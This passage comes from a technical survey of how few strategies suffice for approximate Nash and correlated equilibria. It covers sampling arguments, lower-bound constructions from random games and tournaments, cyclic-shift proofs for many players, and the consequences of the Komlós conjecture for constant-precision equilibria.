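δ + (1 − δ)v₁ − v₁(1 − (1 − δ)²) = δ + v₁(1 − 3δ + δ²).

At δ = (3 − √5)/2, about 0.38, the last bracket is zero, and the gain is at most about 0.38 for every v₁. The published algorithm varies δ with the payoffs, but this fixed weight is enough. The lists have constant length, but the second pair of strategies may use more than a constant number of pure strategies, which allows the algorithm to achieve a bound below 1/2.

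### Payoff matrices with few dimensions or few entries

Some games have sparse *exact* equilibria. The payoffs of players 1 and 2 form matrices A and B, with a row for each action of player 1 and a column for each action of player 2. The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the space its columns span. Lipton and colleagues show that if A has rank r, player 2 can replace σ₂ with a strategy that uses at most r + 1 actions, and the result is still an exact equilibrium with the same payoffs.

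The payoffs of player 1's actions against σ₂ form a weighted average of the columns of A. By Carathéodory's theorem, the same average can be written with new weights on at most r + 1 of the columns used in σ₂. Player 2 can switch to these weights without changing the payoff of any of player 1's actions, so σ₁ remains a best reply. Player 2's new strategy is also a best reply to σ₁, because the remaining actions were already best replies. The same argument applied to B then reduces player 1's strategy to at most rank(B) + 1 actions.

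Suppose that three numbers describe each action, and that each player's payoff is a weighted sum of the products of one player's three numbers with the other's. Both payoff matrices then have rank at most 3, so four actions per player suffice even if each player has a million to choose from. The theorem gives no useful bound for circular rock-paper-scissors, because its matrix has a nonzero determinant and therefore full rank.

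A and B need only be approximately low-rank. If A and B are each within ε of a rank-r matrix in every entry, the sparse equilibrium of the game with those rank-r matrices is a 2ε-Nash equilibrium of the original game, because the payoff difference between any two actions changes by at most 2ε.

Kannan and Theobald study a different condition, that the sum A + B has low rank. This rank is 0 in a zero-sum game. They give polynomial-time algorithms for ε-approximations when the rank is fixed. But the condition doesn't guarantee small supports, because rock-paper-scissors on a circle satisfies it and its only exact equilibrium uses every action.

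Fewer actions also suffice when the payoff matrices have few nonzero entries. Let s be the largest number of a player's own actions that earn more than 0 against any one action of the opponent, so that each column of A and each row of B has at most s nonzero entries. The approximate version of Carathéodory's theorem then gives an ε-Nash equilibrium with on the order of log(s)/ε² actions per player, instead of log(m)/ε². Since s replaces m as the relevant dimension, the bound does not grow with the number of actions if s stays fixed.

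The algorithm in Barman (2015), *Approximating Nash Equilibria and Dense Bipartite Subgraphs via an Approximate Version of Carathéodory's Theorem*, requires only the sum A + B to be sparse. If no column of A + B has more than s nonzero entries, it finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in time m^(O(log(s)/ε²)). This is polynomial in m when s and ε are fixed, and at s = m it matches the time for an exhaustive search over the lists of Lipton and colleagues. The algorithm tries every short list that could approximate the effect of σ₂ on A + B, and for each list it solves a convex optimization problem to find the two strategies. Although the list is short, the strategies may use many pure strategies, and in some games they must. Althöfer's hiding game is zero-sum, so A + B is entirely zero, but the hider still needs on the order of log m locations.

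### Below 1/2, no constant number is enough

Althöfer's hide-and-seek game limits how few strategies can suffice in general. In a zero-sum game, both strategies of an ε-Nash equilibrium are 2ε-optimal, and a hider who uses at most half of the locations secures nothing. In every ε-Nash equilibrium with ε < 1/4, the hider therefore uses more than half of the locations, and so more than (log₂ m)/2 locations.

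Only the hider is vulnerable in this game. Feder, Nazerzadeh and Saberi (2007), in *Approximating nash equilibria using small-support strategies*, raised the threshold from 1/4 to 1/2 with games in which short lists leave both players vulnerable. Briest, Goldberg and Röglin (2008), in *Approximate Equilibria in Games with Few Players*, generalized the argument to more players. The argument for two players goes as follows.

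For each pair of actions, toss a fair coin to decide which player gets 1, and give the other 0. Fix a set of s actions of one player. A given opposing action beats all of them with probability 2^(−s), so the chance that none of the m opposing actions does is (1 − 2^(−s))^m. Each player has C(m, s) such sets. By the union bound, the chance that any set of either player escapes is at most

2·C(m, s)·(1 − 2^(−s))^m.

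At s = (log₂ m)/2, the last factor is at most e^(−√m), which shrinks much faster than C(m, s) grows. So for large m there is a game in which, for every set of s actions of either player, some opposing action beats every action in the set. If both players use at most s actions, each could get 1 by deviating. Their payoffs add up to 1, so one of them gets at most 1/2 and can gain at least 1/2.

For s = 10, the formula drops below 1 at about 104,000 actions. Some game of this size therefore has no 0.49-Nash equilibrium in which both players use ten actions or fewer, though by the sampling theorem every such game has one in which each player uses at most 108. Three actions in total are enough in every game when the tolerance is 1/2, but the number needed just below 1/2 grows like log m in the worst case.

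This bound has no factor of 1/ε², but Klein and Young used random games to prove a lower bound that includes it for small ε. Their bound is for near-optimal strategies, and it carries over to ε-Nash equilibria just as Althöfer's does. The order log(m)/ε² is therefore the best possible in general, as long as log(m)/ε² is below about √m.

### When every action must be nearly a best reply

In the three-action construction, one player uses a possibly terrible action half of the time, which a well-supported equilibrium does not allow. Sampling still gives a well-supported equilibrium with on the order of log(m)/ε² actions, but a large ε reduces the number of actions much less than it does for ordinary approximate equilibria.

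In their note on approximate equilibria, Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou looked for well-supported equilibria in win-lose games, where every payoff is 0 or 1. An action wins against an opposing action if it earns 1 against that action. The game need not be zero-sum, so two actions may both win against each other, or neither may win. If every action wins against at least one opposing action, either of two patterns gives a well-supported equilibrium with at most k actions per player and ε = 1 − 1/k.

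If k actions of each player form a cycle in which each wins against the next, both players can mix uniformly over their k actions. Each of these actions then earns at least 1/k, and no action can earn more than 1.

Suppose no single opposing action beats all k actions in some set. If a player then mixes uniformly over the set, no opposing action earns more than 1 − 1/k, so every opposing action is within 1 − 1/k of a best reply. The opponent can then mix over actions that the k actions beat, so that each of the k earns at least 1/k.

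The note conjectured that every directed graph contains one of these patterns with a bounded k, perhaps even k = 3. If k = 3 suffices, every win-lose game would have a well-supported 2/3-Nash equilibrium in which each player uses three actions. Rounding payoffs to 0 or 1 would extend this result to all two-player games, with ε = 5/6 instead of 2/3.

Anbalagan, Norin and colleagues (2013), in *Polylogarithmic Supports are required for Approximate Well-Supported Nash Equilibria below 2/3*, built games that have no such small equilibria. In these games, N teams have played a round-robin tournament without draws. Player 1 picks one team and player 2 picks a set of k teams. Player 2 wins if player 1's team is in the set, and player 1 wins if that team beat every team in the set.

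Player 2 can beat any k teams that player 1 uses by playing the set of those k teams. Any k sets that player 2 uses contain at most k² teams in total, and if the tournament's results are random and N is large enough, some team beats all of them. So if both players use at most k actions, each has a deviation that earns 1. In a well-supported ε-Nash equilibrium, every action in use must then earn at least 1 − ε.

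For any ε < 1, this means that every action in use wins against some opposing action in use. Following these wins from action to action eventually produces a cycle. If each player uses at most two actions, the cycle has two or four actions. A cycle of two is impossible because the two actions would win against each other, which would require a team to have beaten itself. In a cycle of four, player 2 uses sets X and Y, and player 1 uses a team w in X and a team z in Y. Team z wins against X, so z beat w. Team w wins against Y, so w beat z, which is a contradiction. Therefore, for any ε < 1, at least one player uses three or more actions in every well-supported equilibrium of this game.

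Games that need many strategies for an approximate equilibrium are exceptional. Anbalagan and colleagues cite a result of Bárány, Vempala and Vetta that random games have, with high probability, an *exact* equilibrium with two actions per player. This result does not apply to the random games behind the lower bound at 1/2 because those games are constant-sum, so one player's payoffs determine the other's.

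For larger supports, the cycle may be longer, and the proof needs ε < 2/3. Each action in use must then win against more than a third of the opponent's probability. Anbalagan and colleagues prove that this forces a cycle of four, which the tournament rules out, so at least one player must use more than k actions. A team that beat k² given teams is likely to exist only when N is around 2^(k²). Player 2 then has about 2^(k³) actions, so the bound on the support is of order (log m)^(1/3).

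Every well-supported ε-Nash equilibrium is also an ordinary one, so the bound of order log m is stronger below ε = 1/2. The result is new only for ε from 1/2 up to 2/3. The argument stops working at 2/3 because three actions per player can form a cycle of six, with no cycle of four, in which each action wins against exactly a third of the opponent's probability.

Anbalagan, Huang and colleagues (2015) refuted the conjecture in *Large Supports are required for Well-Supported Nash Equilibria*. For every constant k and every ε < 1, they construct a win-lose game in which at least one player uses more than k actions in every well-supported ε-Nash equilibrium.

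Their starting point resembles circular rock-paper-scissors. Place q points on a circle and let point x win against point z if the distance from z to x, measured in one direction, belongs to a set Y. In the ordinary circular game, Y contains every distance up to half of the circle, and three wins can lead back to the start. A 1973 theorem of Haight in number theory provides a circle and a much less regular Y with two properties:

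- Every distance on the circle is the difference of two distances in Y. If z − z′ = y − y′, then the point z + y′ is the same as z′ + y, and it wins against both z and z′. So any two points lose to a common point.
- No K distances in Y, repetitions allowed, add up to a whole number of turns. A cycle of wins is a list of distances that does add up to whole turns. If its length divides K, repeating it gives K such distances, which is impossible. Choosing a K that is divisible by every small number rules out all short cycles.

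If every pair of points has a common winner, letting each point also beat everything it can reach in a few steps gives larger sets a common winner too. This shortens the cycles by a known factor, so the construction can allow for it in advance. The resulting game has no short cycles, and every small set has a common winner.

For ε between 2/3 and 1, the necessary number of actions is not bounded by any constant and is at most order log m, but the theorem doesn't give its growth rate. These equilibria can still be computed efficiently, since a linear-programming algorithm by Kontogiannis and Spirakis finds well-supported 2/3-Nash equilibria in polynomial time, without restricting their supports.

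### Deviations that must be spread out

The lower bounds all depend on rare actions. In the random game with 104,000 actions, only about 100 beat a given list of ten. A player who knows which ones can exploit the list, but one who must spread their probability over 1,040 actions can put only about a tenth of it on those 100.

*Smooth Nash Equilibria* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2023) defines an equilibrium that considers only deviations spread over enough actions. If a player has m actions and θ is between 1/m and 1, a strategy is θ-smooth when it gives no action a probability above 1/(θm). A smooth strategy therefore uses at least a share θ of all actions, and the best one mixes evenly over the θm actions with the highest payoffs. In a weak ε-approximate θ-smooth Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching to a θ-smooth strategy. At θ = 1/m this is an ordinary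 ε-Nash equilibrium, and at θ = 1 the only deviation considered is uniform play.

For two players, such an equilibrium exists with k-uniform strategies for k of order log(1/θ)/ε², and m does not appear in the bound. The reason is that a sampled list may misjudge a few actions badly, but not a fixed share of them. Let Xᵢ be the error in the payoff of action i against a list of k draws. The lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality gives E[e^(λXᵢ)] ≤ e^(λ²/(8k)) for every λ > 0. The average of e^(λXᵢ) over the θm worst errors is at most 1/θ times its average over all m actions. Taking logarithms, the expected average of the θm worst errors is at most

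(ln(1/θ) + λ²/(8k))/λ,

and the best choice of λ makes this √(ln(1/θ)/(2k)). At θ = 1/m, the familiar ln m returns. At θ = 0.01, 922 draws bring the expected error down to 0.05, whether a player has a million actions or 2^100.

The guarantee is weaker because the definition can be satisfied even when a single action out of a million would earn a player far more than the rest, unless θ is close to 1/m. The *strong* version also requires the players' own strategies to be θ-smooth. This rules out sparse strategies, because each player must use at least θm actions.

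Players can find a weak smooth equilibrium without considering all their actions. A θ-smooth strategy gives no action more than 1/θ times its probability under uniform play, so somewhat more than k/θ uniform draws are likely to include k draws from the smooth strategy. If each player takes a random sample of actions, whose size depends on θ and ε but not on m, then with high probability the whole game has an approximate smooth equilibrium that uses only the sampled actions.

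## Nash equilibria with many players

Most of the sampling proof for two players carries over to n players. Each player again mixes uniformly over k actions drawn from their strategy in an exact Nash equilibrium σ. These mixed strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium if the payoff of every action of every player is within ε/2 of its payoff against σ. There are now mn payoffs to approximate instead of 2m, so the union bound adds a ln n term to the required k.

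The difficulty lies in a single payoff. With two players, the payoff of an action against the opponent's list is an average of k independent numbers. With n players, it is an average over all k^(n−1) ways to pick one entry from each opponent's list. These combinations reuse the same draws, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them directly. Lipton and colleagues needed lists of order n² log m, and Hémon, de Rougemont and Santha reduced this to n log m in 2008. Babichenko and Peretz then proved in *Approximate Nash Equilibria via Sampling* that log n + log m is enough. Every game has a k-uniform ε-Nash equilibrium for every

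k ≥ 8(ln m + ln n + ln(8/ε))/ε².

### Where the factor of n comes from

If one replaces the opponents' strategies with their lists one at a time, the required list length grows with n². Each of the n − 1 replacements adds an error, and these errors must total at most ε/2, so each may be at most ε/(2(n − 1)). By Hoeffding's inequality, the list length grows with the inverse square of the error allowed per replacement.

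Treating all the draws together saves one factor of n. The payoff depends on (n − 1)k independent draws, and changing one draw moves the payoff by at most 1/k. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total error is typically at most about √((n − 1)k)/k = √((n − 1)/k), which is small once k is large compared with n.

This is still too pessimistic, because it allows every opponent to have the largest possible effect at the same time. Suppose player 1 gets 1 if an even number of opponents show heads and 0 otherwise. Any opponent who switches flips the outcome, but if one of the others tosses a fair coin, the switch leaves the expected payoff at 1/2. If player 1's payoff is the share of opponents who show heads, each opponent has an effect of only 1/(n − 1). In general, we can measure an opponent's effect by averaging the payoff over everyone else's actions and computing the variance that remains.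 For any number of opponents, these variances add up to at most the variance of the payoff itself, which is at most 1/4 because the payoff lies between 0 and 1.

### Cyclic shifts

Babichenko and Peretz avoid the loss by sorting the combinations into groups whose members are independent. For example, with three players and k = 3, player 2's list is b₁, b₂, b₃ and player 3's is c₁, c₂, c₃, so player 1 faces nine pairs.

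| Group | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | (b₁, c₁), (b₂, c₂), (b₃, c₃) |
| 2 | (b₁, c₂), (b₂, c₃), (b₃, c₁) |
| 3 | (b₁, c₃), (b₂, c₁), (b₃, c₂) |

No draw occurs twice in a group, so the group's three pairs are independent draws from the equilibrium. With more opponents, a group consists of any combination of list positions and the k − 1 others obtained by repeatedly moving every position forward by one, going from k back to 1. Each draw appears exactly once in the group. This splits the k^(n−1) combinations into k^(n−2) groups of k.

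1. Within one group, Hoeffding's inequality applies. The group's average differs from the true payoff by more than ε/4 with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/8). Call such a group bad.
2. There are far too many groups for a union bound. But the *expected share* of bad groups is also at most 2e^(−kε²/8), whether or not the groups depend on each other. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative random number reaches t with probability at most its expected value divided by t. So the share of bad groups reaches ε/4 with probability at most 8e^(−kε²/8)/ε.
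3. If the share is below ε/4, the payoff is off by less than ε/2. The good groups add at most ε/4 to the error, and the bad ones, each off by at most 1, add less than ε/4.
4. By the union bound over all mn payoffs, the lists fail with probability at most 8mn·e^(−kε²/8)/ε. This is below 1 once k exceeds the bound in the theorem.

Counting bad groups is slightly wasteful. The payoff A against the lists is the average of the group averages. Because the exponential function is convex, E[e^(λ(A − μ))], where μ is the true payoff, is at most the average of the same quantity over the groups. The lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality bounds each of these by e^(λ²/(8k)). So A obeys Hoeffding's inequality just as an average of k independent numbers would, and

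k > 2 ln(2mn)/ε²

is enough. For n = 2 this is the two-player condition, 2 ln(4m)/ε². The numbers of players and actions enter only through their product, so at ε = 0.1 a million players with two actions each need lists of 3,041, the same as two players with a million actions each.

### A hundred players with two actions each

For n = 100, m = 2 and ε = 0.1, the published theorem gives k = 7,745. Each player has only two actions, so the theorem does not usefully bound the support per player. It limits only the precision of the probabilities, which can all be multiples of 1/7,745, so 13 bits per player are enough to write them down.

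In a game of this size, ordinary rounding works better than sampling, which is worthwhile only with more players. Rounding each player's probability of the first action to the nearest multiple of 1/k changes it by at most 1/(2k), so the payoff of any action changes by at most 99/(2k). Players still use only actions that they used in the equilibrium. At k = 990 the payoff change is at most 0.05, and the result is a 0.1-Nash equilibrium.

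| Method, for m = 2 and ε = 0.1 | k for 100 players | k for 1,000,000 players |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 990 | 9,999,990 |
| Sampling, one opponent at a time | 20.8 million | 5.8 × 10^15 |
| Sampling, all draws together (Babichenko) | 419,627 | 11.6 billion |
| Cyclic shifts, as published | 7,745 | 15,113 |
| Cyclic shifts, sharper estimate | 1,199 | 3,041 |

The sharper estimate overtakes rounding at 126 players, and the published one at a little under a thousand.

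None of these numbers limits the size of the joint support. In the game of 50 separate matching-pennies pairs, every 0.1-Nash equilibrium still has 2^100 joint actions in its support, however coarse the individual probabilities are. To use only a short list of joint actions in this game, the players would have to correlate their choices.

### Populations in place of players

In *Small Support Approximate Equilibria in Large Games*, Babichenko (2013) obtained the bound of order n log m with a different proof. The proof replaces each player i with a population of k copies. Each copy has player i's actions and payoffs, and plays against the average behavior of the other n − 1 populations. If every copy picks one action, the shares of the actions in each population are multiples of 1/k, so they form a k-uniform strategy. If no copy can gain more than ε by switching, these strategies are an ε-Nash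 equilibrium of the original game.

A pure ε-equilibrium among the copies gives a well-supported ε-Nash equilibrium, since every action in use belongs to some copy that cannot gain more than ε by switching. Babichenko also states the converse, that every k-uniform ε-Nash equilibrium gives a pure ε-equilibrium among the copies, but this requires the equilibrium to be well-supported, because a copy assigned a very bad action can gain a lot by switching even if its population loses little on average.

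In the population game, a copy that switches strategies changes its population's mix by 1/k, so it changes the payoff of any copy in another population by at most 1/k. A game is λ-Lipschitz if no player can change another's payoff by more than λ. Azrieli and Shmaya had shown that such games have pure approximate equilibria when λ is small enough. According to *Logarithmic Query Complexity for Approximate Nash Computation in Large Games*, a tolerance of λ√(8N ln(2mN)) is enough for N players with m actions each. With 10,000 players, two actions each and λ = 1/10,000, this tolerance is about 0.09.

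To apply the same idea to the population game, let every copy of player i draw an action from σᵢ. The payoff of an action depends on (n − 1)k draws with an effect of at most 1/k each, which leads to

k = 8(n − 1)(ln n + ln m)/ε².

If each player's payoff depends on only d others, d replaces n − 1. The stated k is correct because copies in the same population face the same opponents, so mn tests are enough. The published proof instead counts a separate set of tests for every copy, which would require a larger k in many games.

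Cyclic shifts remove the factor n − 1 here too, so population games are better behaved than Lipschitz games in general. Soleymani and colleagues note that Azrieli and Shmaya used random signs to construct many-player Lipschitz games with no pure approximate equilibrium.

Biologists use population games to describe species whose members are born with different traits. A mixed strategy is then the distribution of traits in a species. In *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application*, Babichenko, Barman and Peretz interpret the theorem as an estimate of how large such a population must be. If each of n species has on the order of log n + log m members, with traits drawn at random from an equilibrium, then probably no individual would do much better with another trait.

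### Random lists and lists that merely exist

The sampling proof bounds both the number of observations of equilibrium play needed for the observed frequencies to form an ε-Nash equilibrium with high probability, and the smallest k that suffices when the lists can be chosen carefully.

Babichenko, Barman and Peretz show that reducing the failure probability to α takes only 8 ln(1/α)/ε² more draws. For the hundred players above, 11,429 observations are enough for 99% reliability. An outside observer can use the frequencies to test whether people are playing an equilibrium. After on the order of log n + log m observations, the test will with high probability accept any δ-Nash equilibrium and reject anything that is not a (δ + ε)-Nash equilibrium.

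For random lists, the order log n + log m is the best possible. If a million players form 500,000 pairs that play matching pennies, and each player tosses a fair coin in each of 15 rounds, a given player shows the same side every time with probability 1/16,384. About 61 players will therefore have only one action on their lists, and in each of their pairs somebody can gain at least 1/3. The chance that there is no such player is about e^(−61).

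Yet this game has an *exact* equilibrium with k = 2, in which every player's list is "heads, tails". Random draws need log n here only because, among so many players, some will draw an unbalanced list. The example therefore gives no lower bound on the k needed for an approximate equilibrium to exist.

The dependence on m is different, because log m is necessary for existence too. In Althöfer's hide-and-seek game, every short list fails, however carefully the hider chooses it. A constant number of actions per player is enough only for very large tolerances. Briest and colleagues show that the threshold is 1 − 1/n, which extends the two-player threshold of 1/2.

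A construction that adds players one at a time reaches this threshold. Suppose the players so far can find an α-Nash equilibrium whenever the newcomer's action is fixed. Fix some action a, let the others play such an equilibrium, and let b be the newcomer's best reply to it. The newcomer plays a with probability p and b otherwise. The newcomer can then gain at most p by deviating, and each of the others at most pα + (1 − p). The two bounds are equal when p = 1/(2 − α), and this value is the new tolerance. A single player can achieve α = 0, so adding players gives tolerances of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The first player uses one action, and every other player uses at most two.

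The random games from the two-player case show that no smaller constant works. With n players, each joint action gives 1 to one player chosen at random and 0 to the rest, so some player's expected payoff is at most 1/n. If m is large enough and all the lists are short, that player can gain at least 1 − 1/n by switching strategies.

### Can k be independent of the number of players?

Babichenko and Peretz end their paper by asking whether there is a number k(ε), independent of the number of players n, such that every game with two actions per player has an ε-Nash equilibrium in which all probabilities have denominators of at most k(ε). If so, exhaustive search would find an ε-Nash equilibrium of such games in polynomial time.

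Whether a constant is enough still appears to be an open question. Arieli and Babichenko (2017), in *Simple approximate equilibria in games with many players*, could neither prove nor disprove it. Deng, Li and colleagues (October 2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, reported a bound independent of n only for a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which a fraction δ of the players may be able to gain more than ε.

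For this weaker kind, the sampling proof needs hardly any change. Each player only has to pass m tests with probability at least 1 − δ. The expected share of players who fail is then at most δ, so some choice of lists has no more failures than that. Arieli and Babichenko obtain

k ≥ 32(ln m + ln(8/(εδ)))/ε²,

which is 30,978 for two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1%. The sharper estimate reduces it to 1,199, whether there are a hundred players or a billion.

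Arieli and Babichenko show that rounding each probability in an exact equilibrium to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/k can fail to satisfy every player when k is constant. In their game, 2b players form b pairs that play matching pennies, and every set of b of these players has an observer. The observer can take a safe payoff of 1/2, or bet that the number of players in the set who choose heads will be within √b of b/2, and get 1 if it is. In the only exact equilibrium, the matching-pennies players choose heads with probability 1/2, and every observer bets because the bet wins about 95% of the time.

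Now let k be odd and at most √b/4. No player can toss a fair coin, so each must lean towards heads or tails by at least 1/(2k), which is at least 2/√b. At least b of the 2b players lean the same way. For the observer of those b players, the expected number of heads differs from b/2 by at least 2√b, which is at least four standard deviations. The bet therefore wins less than 3% of the time, and the observer would gain almost 1/2 by taking the safe payoff. For even k, a small change in the payoffs moves the equilibrium probabilities away from multiples of 1/k. Since n is less than 2^(2b), an approximate equilibrium next to the exact one requires k to grow at least like √(log n).

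This shows only that searching near the exact equilibrium fails. It does not settle the question, because k = 7 is enough for a 0.1-Nash equilibrium of the same game if the observers may change their strategies. The players in the pairs lean by 1/14, so none of them can gain more than about 0.08 by deviating, and each observer then chooses the better of betting and not betting. The observers' choices don't affect anyone else's payoff, so no other player has to change strategy.

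In other games, the search near the exact equilibrium leads to a well-known problem in discrepancy theory, the study of how evenly one can split a collection of objects in two. Take a table of zeros and ones in which each row and each column belongs to a different player. Wherever the table has a 1, the row player and the column player play matching pennies, and each player gets 1 for winning most of their matches, 1/2 for a tie and 0 otherwise. Fair coins are again an equilibrium, and for odd k everyone must lean towards heads or tails. If a row player has t opponents who all lean towards heads, the expected surplus of heads is t/k. For large t this is much larger than the random fluctuation of about √t, and the row player can win almost every time. The leanings must therefore nearly cancel in every row at once, which means giving each column a sign, +1 or −1, so that the signs in each row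 add up to at most a constant times √t.

Beck and Fiala conjectured in 1981 that such signs exist whenever no column contains more than t ones. Arieli and Babichenko proved that, for tables whose row and column counts are all within a constant factor of each other, the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that, for some constant k, one of the ways to lean in these games is a 0.2-Nash equilibrium. At the time, they took this to suggest that the question about constant k was hard.

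The Beck–Fiala conjecture is now proved, because it follows from the more general Komlós conjecture. The Komlós conjecture states that any vectors of length at most 1 can be given signs so that no coordinate of their sum exceeds a fixed constant. *An elementary proof of the Komlós conjecture* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) reports that Guo, Fang and Lu proved it in September 2026 with the constant 3√(2π), about 7.5. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (Hollom, 2026) reports that an AI system found the proof. *Improved Algorithms for Beck–Fiala with Bounded Sets* (Altschuler, 2026) notes that the Beck–Fiala conjecture follows by dividing the table by √t.

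Together with Arieli and Babichenko's equivalence, this implies that a constant k is enough for all these balanced games. If every row and column has exactly t ones, the leanings in each row can be made to add up to at most 7.5√t/k. At k = 75 this bound is a tenth of a standard deviation, and for large t no player can gain more than about 0.04, however many players there are. Solving the same signs problem for the columns gives the bound for the other side. The proof depends on the symmetry of these games, which makes everyone tossing a fair coin an exact equilibrium, and the game with observers shows that the proof cannot extend to all two-action games.

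## Correlated equilibria built from few joint actions

When players randomize independently, an approximate equilibrium can require an enormous number of joint actions. In a game made up of 50 matching-pennies pairs, it requires all 2^100, while a mediator who correlates the pairs needs only four. Few games are that symmetric, but every game has approximate correlated equilibria that use fairly few joint actions. The number can be much smaller if players must decide whether to follow the mediator's recommendation before hearing it than if they can decide afterward.

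### Counting the conditions for an exact equilibrium

The gain from a swap function is the sum of the gains from its individual replacements. A distribution is therefore an exact CE if no player gains by playing another action j′ whenever the mediator recommends j. This gives m(m − 1) conditions per player and nm(m − 1) in all.

Each joint action a defines a point with one coordinate per condition. The coordinate for player i replacing j with j′ is uᵢ(j′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a) if aᵢ = j, and 0 otherwise. A distribution over joint actions corresponds to a weighted average of these points, and the distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no coordinate of the average is positive. By Carathéodory's theorem, some distribution over at most nm(m − 1) + 1 joint actions has the same average, so it is a correlated equilibrium too. Germano and Lugosi (2006) proved this bound in *Existence of sparsely supported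 correlated equilibria* by eliminating joint actions step by step. An exact CCE has only one condition for each player and action, so nm + 1 joint actions are enough.

A game with 100 players and two actions each therefore has an exact CE that uses at most 201 of its 2^100 joint actions. Germano and Lugosi also conclude that few players can mix in a game's CE if it is the only one. This CE must be a Nash equilibrium, because every game has a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is a CE. If r of the 100 players mix, it uses 2^r joint actions. Since 2^r can be at most 201, at most seven players can mix.

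With two players, the bound for CE is useless, since 2m(m − 1) + 1 is more than the m² joint actions in the game. Circular rock-paper-scissors does need all m². An exact CCE can need m joint actions. Suppose two players each name one of m numbers, and the matcher gets 1 if the numbers agree and 0 otherwise. If an exact CCE used fewer than m joint actions, there would be some number the matcher never names. The mismatcher would gain by always naming that number, because it would then never be matched, whereas the matcher gets the game's value, 1/m, in any exact equilibrium.

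Babichenko and colleagues show that exact equilibria can also need more joint actions as the number of players grows. In their game, N pairs of players play variants of matching pennies. In pair i, the first player gets 1 if both show heads, 1/(2^i − 1) if both show tails and 0 otherwise, and the second player gets 1 minus that amount. In the pair's only equilibrium, the first player shows heads with probability 2^(−i). Each of the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, …, 2^(−N) must then be a sum of probabilities of joint actions on the list. The smallest sum, 2^(−N), requires a joint action with probability at most 2^(−N). This is less than the next sum, 2^(−N+1), so that sum requires another joint action, with probability at most 2^(−N+1). The probabilities of these two joint actions add up to less than the third sum, so a third joint action is needed. Repeating this argument for every sum shows that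 the list needs at least N joint actions.

Most of these probabilities don't matter in an approximate equilibrium. At ε = 0.1, every pair from the fourth on can play a fixed joint action, with the first player showing heads and the second tails, because the first player would gain at most 1/15 by switching to tails, which is less than ε. Only the six players in the first three pairs still have to randomize. By Germano and Lugosi's bound for six players with two actions each, 13 joint actions are enough, however many pairs there are.

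### Sampling a coarse correlated equilibrium

For approximate CCE, the sampling proof from zero-sum games works almost unchanged. Draw k joint actions independently from an exact CCE and let the mediator pick one of them uniformly at random. For a fixed player i and action j, each draw has a gain uᵢ(j, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a) between −1 and 1, with an expected value of at most 0. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average gain over the list is ε or more with probability at most e^(−kε²/2). There are mn pairs of a player and an action, so by the union bound the list fails with probability at most

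mn·e^(−kε²/2),

which is below 1 when

k > 2(ln m + ln n)/ε².

The bound does not depend on the number of joint actions, m^n. Hart and Nisan (2013), in *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, explain why for games with two actions per player. The mediator in effect plays a zero-sum game against an opponent who picks a player and a deviation, and in zero-sum games the bound depends only on the opponent's number of actions. Their formula, log n/(2ε²), has a smaller constant because it doesn't adjust for gains that range from −1 to 1.

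For 100 players with two actions each and ε = 0.1, sampling shows that 1,060 joint actions are enough for a 0.1-coarse correlated equilibrium. A 0.1-CE requires one more test per player, for the swap function that exchanges the two recommendations, which raises the number to 1,141. Both numbers are tiny next to the 2^100 possible joint actions, but an exact equilibrium needs at most 201. In the coarse case, sampling gives a shorter list than counting constraints only when there are at least 729 players.

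| Game | Exact CCE, by counting | 0.1-CCE, by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 players, 2 actions each | 201 | 1,060 |
| 1,000,000 players, 2 actions each | 2,000,001 | 2,902 |
| 2 players, 1,000,000 actions each | 2,000,001 | 2,902 |

For two players, the order log(m)/ε² is the best possible. Goldberg and Roth (2013), in *Bounds for the Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria*, observe that in a zero-sum game the two players' separate distributions in an ε-CCE form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. Let w be player 1's expected payoff under the mediator's distribution. Player 1 can't get more than w + ε with any fixed action, so w is at least v − ε, where v is the value of the game. Player 2 can't push player 1 below w − ε, so player 1's own distribution secures at least v − 2ε. In Klein and Young's random games, such a strategy needs on the order of log(m)/ε² actions. Each joint action includes only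 one action for player 1, so the list of joint actions must be at least that long.

### Recommendations that reveal too much

The same proof gives a much weaker result for CE, because each player has m^m swap functions instead of m fixed actions. The union bound now covers n·m^m tests, and it requires

k > 2(m ln m + ln n)/ε².

For two players with a million actions each and ε = 0.1, this is about 2.8 billion joint actions.

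Babichenko and colleagues use a game of matching pennies to show that a better union bound could not improve the result much. Each player chooses heads or tails and also names one of L labels, which don't affect the payoffs, so each has m = 2L actions. A mediator picks one label uniformly at random for both players and tosses a separate fair coin for each. This is an exact CE because the label contains no information about the coins.

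Suppose we draw L joint actions from this equilibrium. About 37% of the draws have a label that occurs nowhere else on the list. A player who hears such a label can look up the opponent's side of the coin, so the player who would have lost can switch and win. The two players' gains therefore add up to at least about 0.37, so one of them gains about 0.18 or more. With a million actions per player, a random list of 500,000 joint actions almost certainly lets one player gain that much.

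Sampling from a Nash equilibrium doesn't help, because if both players choose their labels independently and uniformly, a player whose label occurs only once on the list still knows what the opponent will do. Yet the game has an exact CE with four joint actions, in which both players always name label 1 and the mediator picks one of the four outcomes of the coins. Sampling produces such a short list only if it starts from an equilibrium that uses few labels.

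The labels also make correlated play hard to test from observations. If a distribution attaches one fixed outcome of the coins to each label, the label reveals that outcome, and one of the players could gain at least 1/2. But an observer who doesn't know which outcomes belong to which labels cannot distinguish this distribution from the mediator's equilibrium until some label occurs twice. *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application* uses this to prove that any reliable test for CE needs at least √(m/2) observations, which is over 700 for a million actions. For Nash equilibrium and CCE, the number grows only like log m.

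### Starting from a sparse Nash equilibrium

Babichenko and colleagues repair the proof by sampling twice. How a player would swap an action matters only if the mediator might recommend that action. So if the mediator recommends at most b different actions to each player, the proof has to consider only m^b swap functions per player.

1. Take an ε/2-Nash equilibrium in which each player uses at most b actions, with b of order (log m + log n + log(1/ε))/ε². The sampling theorem for many players guarantees that one exists.
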